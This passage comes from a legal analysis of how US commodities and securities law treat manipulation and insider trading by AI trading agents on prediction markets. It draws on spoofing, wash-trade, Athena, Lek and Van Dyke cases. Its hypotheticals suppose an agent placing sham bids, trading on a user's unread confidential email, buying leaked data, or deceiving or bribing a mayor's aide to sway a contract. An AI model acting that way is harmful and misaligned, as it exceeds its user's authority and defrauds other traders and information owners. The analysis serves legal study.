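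Investigators can instead look for indirect evidence, the simplest being how the price moved. If it was 40 cents before the bid, 46 while the bid was open and 40 again ten minutes later, with no change in the forecast, the bid probably caused the rise. The same contract on another exchange may provide a comparison if it stayed at 40 cents, but the gap must be larger than the usual difference between the two exchanges.

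Related contracts can provide firmer evidence. The chance of reaching 90°F cannot exceed the chance of reaching 88°F, so if Yes on 90°F rises to 46 cents while Yes on 88°F stays at 44, the two prices are inconsistent. A trader could buy Yes on 88°F for 44 cents and No on 90°F for 54, spending 98 cents in total. At least one contract will pay $1 whatever the temperature, and both will pay if it reaches 88 but not 90, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of at least two cents. The inconsistency doesn't show which price was wrong, or that anyone manipulated it, since prices of thinly traded contracts are often slow to adjust.

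The CFTC can also look at how the price came about. Its older decisions treat a price as artificial if something other than legitimate supply and demand helped to produce it. A sham bid for 40,000 contracts would meet that test, and the CFTC would not need to know the true chance of a hot day. This is probably the most workable approach for event contracts, but it still depends on intent, because a bid is a sham only if the bidder did not mean to buy. If the CFTC cannot say whose intention counts when an AI agent bids, it will have trouble showing both that the price was artificial and that somebody meant it to be.

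For these reasons, price manipulation is probably the weakest of the main charges against Maria or her provider. A contract that traded at 97 cents when the event was nearly impossible according to every forecast would support a stronger case than one that moved from 40 to 46 cents.

### Trading just before the close

The ban on disorderly trading at the close covers the period in which an exchange determines a settlement price. Traders in ordinary futures sometimes buy heavily then to raise the value of a position they already hold, a practice known as banging the close. Recklessness is enough for a violation, and even unfilled orders can violate the ban. Building a large position shortly before the period can also violate it if the trader intended to disrupt the close or recklessly ignored the risk.

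This matters less for most event contracts, because the event determines the payout. Maria's agent could push Yes to 99 cents in the last minute of trading and still receive nothing if the temperature peaked at 89°F. For a swap, the CFTC applies the ban only if the exchange has determined that the contract has a settlement or pricing period.

Some event contracts could still give traders a reason to manipulate prices. An exchange's rules might settle a contract at its last traded price if the event is cancelled. An agent that read about an imminent cancellation could then profit by pushing the price up in the final minutes. A contract might also depend on the price of oil or another commodity at a stated time, which would give its holders a reason to disrupt trading in that commodity.

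The guidance recommends that traders assess market conditions before placing an order. A provider could program its agent to check how many contracts are available to trade at nearby prices and to split up any order large enough to move those prices. Such a check would be good evidence that the provider had not been reckless.

### Two agents with one owner

Suppose Maria runs two agents, each with its own account in her name. The first bought 5,000 Yes contracts at 40 cents and now offers them at 46, and the second buys them. Maria has only moved $2,300 and 5,000 contracts between her own accounts, but other traders see a sale at 46 cents.

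If Maria arranged this, it is a wash trade. The CFTC looks for a purchase and a sale of the same contract at the same or a similar price, made with the intent to avoid a genuine transaction in the market. Section 4c(a) also prohibits trades that cause an exchange to record a price that is not "true and bona fide". If the first agent then sold other contracts to people who trusted the 46-cent price, Maria could also face a charge under Rule 180.1.

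Her lawyer might argue that the statute's wording excludes some event contracts. As quoted in Ripple, the wash-trade section covers a transaction that people use, or may use, to hedge a risk, determine a commodity's price or deliver a commodity. An electricity company could plausibly hedge with a temperature contract, but the hedging use of a contract on the colour of a celebrity's dress is less obvious. The CFTC's enforcement staff do not appear to distinguish between event contracts in this way. Dechert notes that their advisory of February 2026 lists wash sales among the practices that the agency can police on any DCM, including those that offer event contracts.

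The two agents might also trade with each other by accident. One uses weather models, estimates the chance at 35% and offers to sell. The other uses local news, estimates it at 50% and offers to buy. They trade at 42 cents, and neither can see whose order it is trading against. Both orders reflect real estimates of the weather, and nobody intended to avoid the market, so this is probably not a wash trade under the CEA. If it happens every day and Maria has read the alerts, it becomes harder to believe that the trades are accidental.

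Exchange rules can be stricter than the statute. CME's rule against wash trades covers people who reasonably should have known that the purpose of the orders was to avoid a genuine market position. An event-contract exchange with the same wording could discipline Maria for repeated trades between her agents without proving her intent, but it would have to show that the trades had this purpose and that she reasonably should have known it.

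Software can prevent most accidental cases. Many exchanges offer self-match prevention, which cancels one of two orders with the same owner's code before they can trade with each other. This works only if the exchange knows that both accounts belong to Maria. The exchange should also watch how traders use the function, since Oystacher allegedly used a similar one to withdraw his decoys.

The answer changes again if the second agent belongs to Maria's neighbour, because a sale between the two agents then moves risk from one person to another. But if both agents use the same provider and exchange messages, they might agree on a price and quantity before either sends an order. Traders must generally open their orders to competition from the whole market, and the CFTC prohibits prearranged trades that avoid it. The exchange's records would show no sign of the agreement, so investigators would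 need the agents' messages from the provider.

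## How securities law treats the same trading

If Maria's agent bets on a company instead of the weather, the contract may be a security. The SEC's rules on manipulation would then apply in place of the CEA's. Several resemble the CEA's, but a few require only negligence, so a careless provider faces more legal risk from the SEC.

### When an event contract belongs to the SEC

In 2010 Congress gave the SEC authority over security-based swaps and left most other swaps to the CFTC. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026) lists three kinds of security-based swap. The first depends on a single security or loan, and the second on a narrow index of securities. The third depends on an event relating to a single issuer (a company that has issued shares or bonds), but only if the event "directly affects" the issuer's financial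 statements, condition or obligations.

Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the word "directly". Davis Polk's *SEC and CFTC consider updating derivatives classification rules for innovative financial products* gives the example of a contract on how many vehicles a car company will deliver in a quarter. Deliveries produce revenue, which appears in the company's financial statements, so the contract could be a security-based swap. But almost everything a company does eventually affects its accounts, and "directly" must exclude some of it.

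An event contract that pays $1 if a share closes above $50 looks much like a binary option, which pays a fixed sum or nothing. The SEC alone regulates options on securities, which are excluded from the definitions of both swap and security-based swap. In their joint request, the agencies ask what distinguishes event contracts like this one from the binary options that securities exchanges already list.

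| Contract | Likely classification | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| New York reaches 90°F | Swap or future | CFTC |
| A car company delivers a stated number of vehicles | Swap or security-based swap | Unsettled |
| A company defaults on its bonds | Probably a security-based swap | Probably SEC |
| A company's shares close above $50 | Option on a security or security-based swap | Probably SEC |

The classification also determines whether Maria may buy the contract. North and colleagues explain that firms may sell security-based swaps only to "eligible contract participants", mainly institutions and wealthy people, unless the sale takes place on a national securities exchange, and that no such exchange offered them in April 2026. Retail customers can buy listed options on securities, but an exchange cannot list these options by certifying them itself, as a DCM can with its contracts.

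Two similar contracts can fall under different agencies. On 13 October 2026, the SEC allowed the securities exchange Cboe to list binary options on figures that companies report with their earnings. The options cover 23 companies (Tupikova, 2026, *SEC Approves Cboe Binary Options on 23 Companies' KPIs*), and Cboe's rules set the payout at $1 (Cboe, 2026). The SEC's chairman said the approval does not rule out CFTC jurisdiction over differently structured contracts on the same figures (Atkins, 2026, *Statement on the Commission's Approval of a Proposed Rule Change*). An agent could therefore place the same misleading bid on two exchanges and break securities law on one and the CEA on the other.

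An agent that trades both shares and event contracts is under both regimes. Its share orders pass through a securities broker, which must apply the SEC's market access controls. The agent's provider may also need to register as an investment adviser, because the provider is paid to advise on securities.

### The memorandum of March 2026 and what followed

The SEC and CFTC have often fought over new products. On 11 March 2026 they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding*, which replaced one from 2018. They agreed to clarify product definitions together, share data on request and coordinate surveillance. When an investigation may involve both agencies, they intend to identify the overlap at the outset and, where appropriate, confer before either sends a Wells notice, which tells the recipient that staff plan to recommend charges. They may also discuss which charges to bring and which agency should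 file first.

This could help with an agent that buys shares in one market to profit in another, because each agency can otherwise easily see only half of the trading. But the memorandum creates no legal obligations, leaves each agency's jurisdiction unchanged and lets either agency decline to share information. Maria could not defend herself by showing that the agencies had failed to consult each other.

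In June, the agencies issued their joint request for "principled, objective criteria" for sorting event contracts into swaps, security-based swaps and securities options, but proposed none of their own. The October proposal to include certain event contracts in the definition of a swap, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), came from the CFTC alone. The agencies do not appear to have adopted a joint rule by early December.

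Even if the SEC and CFTC agreed about an event contract on a company, a court could disagree with both, as one might over single-stock futures. In early November the CFTC let exchanges list perpetual futures on individual stocks, which track a share price and have no expiry date. A group backed by Cboe sued almost immediately, according to Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*. The SEC supported the CFTC in court. The judge refused to halt trading but thought the challengers were likely to win, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Kalshi Stock Perpetuals Face Suit as Judge Doubts CFTC Authority*.

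### The provisions and the state of mind they require

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 contains most of the rules on manipulation. Its section 9(a)(2) is easy to confuse with section 9(a)(2) of the CEA. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities, including security-based swaps.

| Provision | What it prohibits | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that creates active trading in a security or moves its price | The purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
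| Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation or deception in connection with buying or selling a security | Intent, though courts generally accept recklessness for deception |
| Rule 9j-1 | Fraud and manipulation involving security-based swaps, including manipulation of a payment under one | Intent or recklessness for most of the rule; negligence for the parts modelled on section 17(a)(2) and (3) |
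| Securities Act section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through a false or misleading statement | Negligence |
| Securities Act section 17(a)(3) | A practice that operates as a fraud on the buyer | Negligence |

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b), but not under section 17(a)(2) or (3). The Court read section 17(a)(3) as addressing the effect of conduct on investors, not the culpability of the person responsible.

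Section 17(a)(3) is therefore the provision most likely to make a careless provider liable when the CEA's manipulation rules would not. Suppose the agent's sham-looking bid for 40,000 contracts had been for securities, and the provider had never tested how the agent behaves when it has something to sell. The SEC could argue under Section 17(a)(3) that the bid deceived the people who bought the agent's 5,000 contracts, and that a reasonable provider would have found the problem in testing. For event contracts, Rule 180.1 would require the CFTC to show that the provider was at least reckless.

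Maria would be harder to hold liable. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and a novice who chose an established provider and followed its instructions may have taken enough. The case against her would be stronger if she had dismissed a warning about the agent's cancelled orders.

Section 17(a)(3) has limits even against the provider. The contract must be a security and the fraud must affect a buyer, so the section applies more readily to an agent that talks a price up and then sells than to one that pushes a price down and then buys. The SEC must also show that the provider itself, not just its customer, engaged in the practice. Most courts do not let private investors sue under section 17(a), and a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

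The provider could also repeat its argument under Rule 180.1 that a bid deceives nobody if no person meant to cancel it, because a negligence standard changes only the required state of mind. The Supreme Court's emphasis on effects gives the SEC a stronger response to this argument than the CFTC has, but the SEC does not appear to have tested it in a case about an AI agent.

Section 17(a)(2) is less useful because the SEC must prove that the defendant obtained money through a misleading statement. A provider that wrongly advertises its agent as "tested against manipulation" has made a misleading statement, but to sell software rather than a security. If the provider is an investment adviser, the SEC could use section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, which also requires only negligence. That section protects the adviser's clients, so it would help Maria but not the people who traded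 with her agent. The CEA has a similar ban on fraud by trading advisors, and courts have applied part of it without requiring intent.

### Athena's last two seconds

The SEC brought its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research of New York, over a program that people had designed to move prices. The firm called the program "Gravy".

Nasdaq sets each stock's closing price in an auction at 4 p.m. Shortly before, it publishes any imbalance between buy and sell orders for that auction. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena placed an order to sell in the auction. It then bought the same stock in ordinary trading, saving many purchases for the last two seconds before the close. Those purchases pushed up the market price and, with it, the closing price at which Athena sold. If Athena bought 10,000 shares for an average of $20 and sold them in the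 auction at $20.05, it made $500 before costs.

The SEC found that Athena did this on almost every trading day from June to December 2009, in thousands of stocks. In the seconds before the close, when other traders had almost no time to respond, its orders made up more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks.

Internal emails showed that the firm understood the effect. Employees wrote about "owning the game", and one urged colleagues in a message to trade in large enough amounts. Staff had also compiled a spreadsheet of the price movements that an early version of the program caused. In October 2014 Athena paid a $1 million penalty to settle charges under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, without admitting or denying the findings.

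Athena said its trading had supplied shares when the market needed them. That defence has some merit, because filling an imbalance at the close is useful. The SEC objected only to the last-second trades that Athena used to improve its own price. An AI agent told to profit from closing auctions could find the same method by trial and error. Investigators would then have its orders and perhaps its written reasoning, but no email in which a person approved the method.

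### Layering through Lek Securities

In *SEC v. Lek Securities*, the SEC sued a New York broker, run by Samuel Lek, that gave a manipulative customer access to American exchanges. The customer, Avalon FA, was a trading firm based in Ukraine whose traders worked mainly outside the United States.

The traders used layering, a form of spoofing in which someone places orders at several prices to create a false picture of supply or demand. Like Coscia, Avalon cancelled these orders once it had traded on the other side of the market. The SEC's expert searched the records for a "loud" side with many orders, mostly cancelled, and a "quiet" side that traded. The SEC alleged hundreds of thousands of instances of layering between 2010 and 2016, with profits of about $21 million.

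The SEC also identified 668 occasions on which Avalon bought or sold shares to move the prices of options on those shares. Avalon often lost money on the shares but made more on the options, for a total profit of more than $7 million.

The SEC sued in 2017, charging the broker Lek Securities and Samuel Lek with manipulating the market themselves and with aiding Avalon's manipulation. Section 20(e) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation. Regulators and exchanges had repeatedly questioned Lek Securities about Avalon's trading. The broker introduced a control against layering, known as Q6, but according to the SEC, it loosened the control after Avalon complained.

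The defendants argued, as Coscia had, that their orders were real. Judge Denise Cote rejected this argument in August 2017 and let the case proceed. Lek Securities and Samuel Lek settled shortly before trial in 2019. The broker paid a $1 million penalty and gave up about $526,000, and Samuel Lek paid $420,000. In November 2019 a jury found Avalon and the two men who ran it liable for both schemes.

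The jury therefore never decided the case against the broker, but the SEC's theory still shows when a broker risks liability. Maria's broker would not be an accomplice merely because it connected an agent that later misbehaved, but it would be much more exposed to liability if it had read alerts about the agent's cancelled bids and then raised the alert threshold to keep the provider's business.

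### Can a real trade be manipulative?

Layering involves orders that the trader does not want filled, whereas Athena wanted its orders filled and traded openly with willing sellers. American courts disagree about whether the trader's purpose alone can make such trading manipulative.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, at first had misgivings about treating a real purchase as a crime because of its purpose. In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), prosecutors said that John Mulheren had bought 75,000 shares of Gulf & Western to push the price to $45 for another investor. The court assumed that this theory was valid but reversed the conviction because it found too little evidence.

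Courts then divided over whether purpose alone could make real trades illegal. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could. *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, decided the same year by the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, involved a fund that had sold large numbers of a company's shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The court held that this was not manipulation unless the fund had also put false information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand.

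A trial judge in New York proposed a narrower test in *SEC v. Masri* (2007). The SEC accused an investor of buying shares near the close to keep the price from falling to a level where he would lose money on options he had sold. The judge held that such purchases could be manipulative if the investor would not have made them without the intent to affect the price. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit accepted that open-market trades can be manipulative when the trader has manipulative intent.

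Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued against punishing any real trades as manipulation in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They reasoned that every large purchase tends to raise the price, so a court has no objective way to tell manipulation from investment. They also thought manipulation by trading usually defeats itself, because the manipulator pushes the price up while buying and down while selling.

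Their second argument is much weaker when the trader has a side bet. Avalon could afford to lose money on shares because it earned more on options. Event contracts make this strategy even easier, because a one-cent price move can turn a worthless contract into one that pays $1.

The Second Circuit considered a bet of this kind under the CEA in *United States v. Phillips* (2025). Neil Phillips, a hedge fund manager, had an interest in an option that paid $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand. On 26 December 2017 he had a bank sell dollars for rand, roughly $725 million in total, until the rate crossed that level. The court upheld his conviction for commodities fraud, although the currency trades were real. DRW's bids in *CFTC v. Wilson* differed because DRW wanted to trade at the prices it bid.

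### Buying shares to win an event contract

Suppose Maria's agent has paid $4,000 for 10,000 Yes contracts on whether a small company's shares will close at $5 or more. Shortly before the close, the shares trade at $4.97. The agent buys 2,000 of them for an average of $5, and they close at $5.02. The contracts pay $10,000. The next morning the agent sells the shares at $4.95 and loses $100, leaving a profit of $5,900 before fees.

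The SEC has authority over the share purchases however the event contract is classified. Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act fits poorly because the agent's goal was a closing price above $5, which it could reach without inducing anyone else to trade. Rule 10b-5 fits better, at least in New York. Under the *Masri* test, the SEC would have to show that the agent would not have bought the shares without the event contracts. In the Third Circuit, it would also have to show deception, perhaps by arguing that buying in the final minute gave a false impression of demand.

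Investigators could apply the *Masri* test by rerunning the agent's decision without the 10,000 contracts. If the agent still buys the shares because it values them at $6, the purchase looks like an investment that happened to help its bet. Whatever the result, the SEC would have to connect the plan to a person.

The classification of the event contract determines which further charges are available:

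| If the contract is | Closest charge | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A security-based swap | Rule 9j-1 | Well, because the rule covers manipulation of a payment as well as a price |
| An option on a security | Rule 10b-5 | As for the shares, with the same disagreement among courts |
| A swap or future under the CFTC | Rule 180.1 | Well in the Second Circuit, after *Phillips* |

The CFTC's spoofing ban would not cover any of these cases, because the agent's share orders went to a stock exchange and were meant to be filled.

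Negligence would not help the SEC much here either, because Section 17(a)(3) requires a fraud on a buyer in an offer or sale. The people who sold shares to the agent received slightly more than they otherwise would have. Buyers in the closing auction may have overpaid, but the agent sold them nothing. The people who lost money had bet on No, probably before the agent bought any shares. A provider that carelessly failed to foresee this tactic might therefore escape liability for manipulation under both regimes.

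## Judging trades on inside information and attempts to influence the event

Insider trading in shares typically involves someone who owes a duty to a company's shareholders. A contract on New York's temperature has no shareholders, and commodities law lets people trade on facts that nobody else knows, provided they don't obtain or use those facts through fraud or a breach of duty. Maria's agent complicates this because it can read confidential material she has never seen. If it can also send email or make payments, it may be able to change the event it has bet on.

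### Whose information a trader may use

Commodity markets exist partly so that businesses can act on private knowledge. A farming company that sees its own crop failing can buy wheat futures before the news gets out. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC's rule against deceptive devices, the company generally need not tell the seller what it knows.

The rule does prohibit misappropriation, which means secretly using information in breach of a duty to its owner. The Supreme Court accepted this theory for securities in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), where a law-firm partner had traded on a client's plan to take over another company. The partner deceived his firm and its client, not the people who sold to him. The owner's permission therefore matters. If the farming company asks an employee to trade for it on the crop report, the employee deceives nobody.

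In 2010, Congress separately banned trading on federal government secrets. Section 4c(a)(3) of the CEA covers federal employees and members of Congress who use such information for personal gain. Section 4c(a)(4) covers officials who pass it on, people who knowingly trade on what an official passed them, and people who steal it. Lawyers call these provisions the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the star of *Trading Places* (1983), a film about a plot to obtain a government crop report early.

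| Information | May Maria trade on it? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Her own research | Yes | None |
| Her own plans, such as whether to run for office | Not on an exchange that bars people who can influence the outcome | Exchange rules |
| Her employer's secrets | Only with her employer's permission | Rule 180.1 |
| Federal secrets from her own government job | No | Section 4c(a)(3) |
| Federal secrets from an official who leaked them for gain | Not if she knows where they came from | Section 4c(a)(4) |
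| State secrets from her own government job | Probably not | Rule 180.1, because the separate ban covers only federal information |

### The editor, the candidate and the engineer

The CFTC's enforcement staff described Kalshi's first two insider-trading cases in an advisory of 25 February 2026. *CFTC Flags Insider Risks in Prediction Markets as Kalshi Sanctions Two Traders* (Kirui, 2026) reported that one trader edited videos for a YouTube channel and bet on contracts about that channel. He traded about $4,000 in August and September 2025. Kalshi made him give up $5,397.58 in profit, fined him $15,000 and barred him for two years.

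The other trader was a candidate for governor of California who bet about $200 on his own candidacy. Kalshi took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and barred him for five years. The objection was that he could affect the result. The misappropriation theory doesn't fit his case, because his plans were his own. Under the advisory, as Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) summarises it, a trader may break exchange rules or federal law either by trading with direct or indirect influence over the outcome or by using confidential information in breach of an existing duty.

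In April, Kalshi disciplined three more candidates for betting on their own campaigns, according to Lowenstein's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. In May, the CFTC sued Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer whom the FBI allegedly linked to Polymarket accounts through an Italian identity card. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* reports that he allegedly made about $1.2 million by trading at least 23 contracts using unpublished data on Google's most popular searches of 2025. The case rests mainly on section 6(c)(1), the statute behind Rule 180.1.

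### The bets on Nicolás Maduro's capture

The first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market concerns Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he helped plan the operation in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. He opened a Polymarket account on 26 December 2025 and placed about 13 bets on Maduro's removal and American military action in Venezuela. He staked roughly $34,000 and allegedly made about $410,000. He used a VPN to reach Polymarket's offshore platform, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026).

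Prosecutors charged him with three violations of the CEA, each with a maximum sentence of ten years, as well as wire fraud and an unlawful monetary transaction. The CFTC filed its own civil case. In its announcement, carried by Mondo Visione, the CFTC called this its first insider-trading case over event contracts and its first use of the Eddie Murphy rule.

According to Manatt's *The Van Dyke Enforcement Actions*, the commodities fraud charge matters most for companies' compliance. Unlike the charges about government secrets, it depends on a theory that also protects a private employer's information.

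Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that he was gambling and had not bought swaps, because Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect. At a hearing in October, Judge Margaret Garnett responded by asking about Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that she later refused to dismiss the case but left the swap question for trial, and that jury selection began on 7 December. Whether the contracts were swaps could decide three of the five charges.

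The defence also wanted to argue that Van Dyke had kept his nondisclosure agreements, since he never revealed the operation to anyone. Judge Garnett ruled that his lawyers could not present this as a defence to insider trading. The breach lies in using the information for private gain, even if it stays secret. An AI agent's user might also argue that they disclosed nothing, because an agent can trade on a confidential document without showing it to anyone.

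Prosecutors have evidence of what Van Dyke himself knew and did. He allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email. If an agent finds secret information and trades on it unprompted, its user may never do anything that provides similar evidence.

### An agent with access to work email

Suppose Maria works for a company that compiles a weekly music chart, and an exchange lists contracts on which song will be number one. On Thursday a colleague emails her the finished chart, which the company will publish on Friday. Maria doesn't open the email, but her agent can read her inbox. It buys 1,000 Yes contracts on the winning song at 30 cents each and makes $700 before fees.

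Maria owed her employer a duty to keep the chart confidential and not to profit from it. If she had read the email and placed the order herself, her case would resemble the one against the Google engineer. But she didn't know which song had won when the agent bought the contracts.

Investigators can often show what a human insider knew but struggle to show that this knowledge caused the trade. An executive who sold shares before bad news may say that they needed money for a house. An AI agent's log, by contrast, may show that it opened an email at 2:03 p.m. and sent the order at 2:04, and investigators can rerun the decision without the email to see whether the agent still buys. They could then prove that the email caused the trade without proving that the agent's user knew what was in it.

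### Whether the agent's knowledge is Maria's

If a human assistant had read the email and traded for Maria, a court could often treat the assistant's knowledge as hers, because agency law generally attributes to an employer what its staff learn in the course of their work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, does not extend this rule to software, which it treats as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, the AI agent has no knowledge to attribute to Maria, and the email is more like a letter she has not opened.

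A court could instead ask what the programmer knew. Singapore's highest court did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading firm's program sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price. The buyers' side argued that the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake. The court examined the programmer's state of mind from the time the program was written until the trades, and rejected the argument. That approach suited a program with fixed rules, but it would achieve little in Maria's case, because the provider's engineers had never heard of the chart and had written no rule about it.

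Recklessness is a more workable basis for liability under Rule 180.1. Maria might be reckless if she knew that the agent searched her inbox, that her inbox contained unpublished charts, and that the agent traded music contracts. She would not need to have read the particular email. If she had connected her inbox so that the agent could manage her calendar, and had no idea that it would use her mail for trading, she was probably only careless, which Rule 180.1 does not punish.

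Her position would change if the agent sent her a summary on Friday saying it had bought the song because of the chart in her email. If she then left the inbox connected, the next such trade would be much harder for her to defend.

This approach seems to reward users who never read their summaries, but the doctrine of wilful blindness limits that advantage. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said the doctrine applies to someone who believes a fact is highly likely to be true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Ignoring a dull weekly report would not meet that test, but switching it off to avoid learning about suspicious trades might.

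If an exchange has barred Maria's account from trading music-chart contracts because of her job, it avoids much of this uncertainty, since it does not need to establish what she knew.

### One customer's secrets in another customer's trades

Daniel, another customer of Maria's provider, advises an airline in a pay dispute. He asks his agent to summarise a confidential draft agreement with the pilots' union. The provider lets its agents share notes so that they can learn from one another. Maria's agent finds a note that a deal is close and buys contracts on the strike ending by Friday.

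Daniel owed a duty to the airline, and the provider owed one to Daniel if it had promised to keep his documents confidential. Maria owed no duty to Daniel or the airline, and she had no reason to suspect that her agent could see Daniel's work. A case against her would therefore be weak, even though she received the profit.

The provider is in a worse position. Its engineers knew that the agents shared notes, though none knew about the pay deal. A prosecutor might try to combine what different parts of the company knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). That case concerned a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, and courts have been more reluctant to find an intent to defraud by combining several employees' knowledge. Here, some of the information to be combined would be in a software file that no employee had read.

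The CFTC would have a better argument that the provider was reckless to let agents trade on a pool of notes that included customers' confidential documents. The provider might reply that its terms allowed it to use customers' data to improve the service. Such a vague term is weak evidence that Daniel agreed to this use, and he could not consent for the airline.

Customers' orders are confidential too. In 2018 the CFTC sued EOX Holdings, a Houston energy broker, alleging that one of its employees had shared customers' trading information with a favoured client whose account he also traded. A provider's software could do something similar if it had Maria's agent buy just before Daniel's agent bought 20,000 contracts, so that she gained when his order raised the price. The provider can prevent both problems by keeping each customer's documents, notes and pending orders separate.

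### Leaked data from an unknown source

An agent might also buy information. Suppose an anonymous seller offers the US inflation figure for $40 on the day before the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it. Maria's agent pays, finds that the number is higher than traders expect, and buys inflation contracts.

If the seller is a forecaster who made a good guess, the trade is lawful. If an official leaked the figure for personal gain, the leak broke section 4c(a)(4), but a buyer breaks that section only by knowingly using the figure. The separate provision on theft also covers people who recklessly ignore signs that the information is nonpublic and could move prices. It is uncertain whether someone who buys a stolen figure "misappropriates" it.

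If the leak came from a private company, a court would probably borrow from securities law. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip for a personal benefit, and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Neither Maria nor anyone at the provider knew who the seller was.

A very accurate record of predictions can be a warning sign of inside information. Suppose skilled forecasters get the published figure exactly right 40% of the time, and the seller has done so for twelve months in a row. The chance of doing that by skill alone is 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000. A provider that had those results and kept buying from the seller would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

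The agent might write "this is probably a leak" before it buys. If the law treats software only as an instrument, that sentence doesn't prove that Maria knew of a leak. The sentence would matter more if the provider's monitoring had flagged it and an employee had dismissed the alert. A provider can avoid the problem by limiting agents to approved data sellers that disclose their sources, and by requiring a person to approve any others.

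### Events that traders can bring about

The CEA's definition of an excluded commodity includes an event that has an economic consequence and is "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". Congress evidently assumed that people would bet on events they could not control. But this phrase is part of a definition and does not forbid a trader from influencing an event.

Control over the event can work in a trader's favour. The CFTC's special power to prohibit contracts on war, gaming and similar activities applies to excluded commodities, which are defined to include events beyond the parties' control. If one party controls the event, a lawyer could argue that it falls outside this definition and therefore outside that power. The definition of a swap doesn't require the event to be beyond the parties' control, so the trader would still be subject to the rules on fraud and manipulation.

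The main safeguard is a rule that exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. CFTC staff discussed this rule in Advisory 26-08 on 12 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that staff were concerned about contracts whose outcome one person or a few people can decide, for example through a referee's decisions. They also mentioned injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct and fights between players.

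CFTC staff encouraged exchanges to consider whether such contracts carry a heightened risk of manipulation or price distortion, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The staff did not ban the contracts. Their examples came from sport, but a mayor can decide the outcome of a contract on the mayor's own speech at least as easily as a referee can decide the outcome of one on a penalty.

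In June, the CFTC proposed a rule on contracts contrary to the public interest and listed manipulation, unreliable settlement and misuse of inside information among the factors it would weigh. Katten explains that an exchange could help its case by barring traders with inside information and watching for unusual trading. The proposal also treated a contract on whether a foreign leader leaves office as involving assassination, unless its terms limited which kinds of departure counted. A contract like "Maduro out by January 31" would have fallen into that category.

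Exchanges cannot study every contract closely. The CFTC estimates, in a figure quoted by Katten, that they listed about 162,000 contracts a day in April 2026, up from 1,600 a year earlier. Many exchanges rely on template filings that describe a broad family of products. A template for contracts on speeches might set out how the exchange will verify the words spoken but not cover who writes each speech.

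### A contract on a phrase

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would say, and mentioned that he had been following the prediction market. Bettors had staked about $84,000, and he decided the outcome of several of their contracts in a few seconds. He did this without an AI agent, but the episode shows how easily such an outcome can be changed.

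Suppose a contract pays $1 if a city's mayor says "congestion charge" at a press conference on Thursday. Maria's agent has bought 5,000 Yes contracts at 20 cents, for $1,000, and has access to her email and a payment card. The expected gain from influencing the mayor is:

gain = number of contracts × (new probability − old probability)

If a well-timed email to the mayor's press office raises the chance of the phrase being used from 20% to 35%, it adds $750 to the expected value of the agent's 5,000 contracts (5,000 × $0.15) and costs almost nothing to send. Making the phrase certain would be worth up to $4,000, which the agent could spend on a bribe. With a $50 limit on the event, the agent could hold only 250 contracts, and certainty would be worth at most $200.

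| What the agent does | Closest charge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the press office an honest question about the charge | Probably none | The email deceives nobody |
| Poses as a reporter and asks about the charge | Rule 180.1 or wire fraud | The lie was told to the mayor's staff, not to traders |
| Pays an aide to add the phrase to the speech | Bribery, wire fraud or Rule 180.1 | Whether any person authorised or knew of the payment |
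| Gets an advance copy of the speech from an aide | Rule 180.1 | Whether anyone knew that the aide had breached a duty |
| Sends the exchange a doctored transcript | Rule 180.1, or the crime of wilfully giving an exchange false information | Whether anyone knew that it was false |

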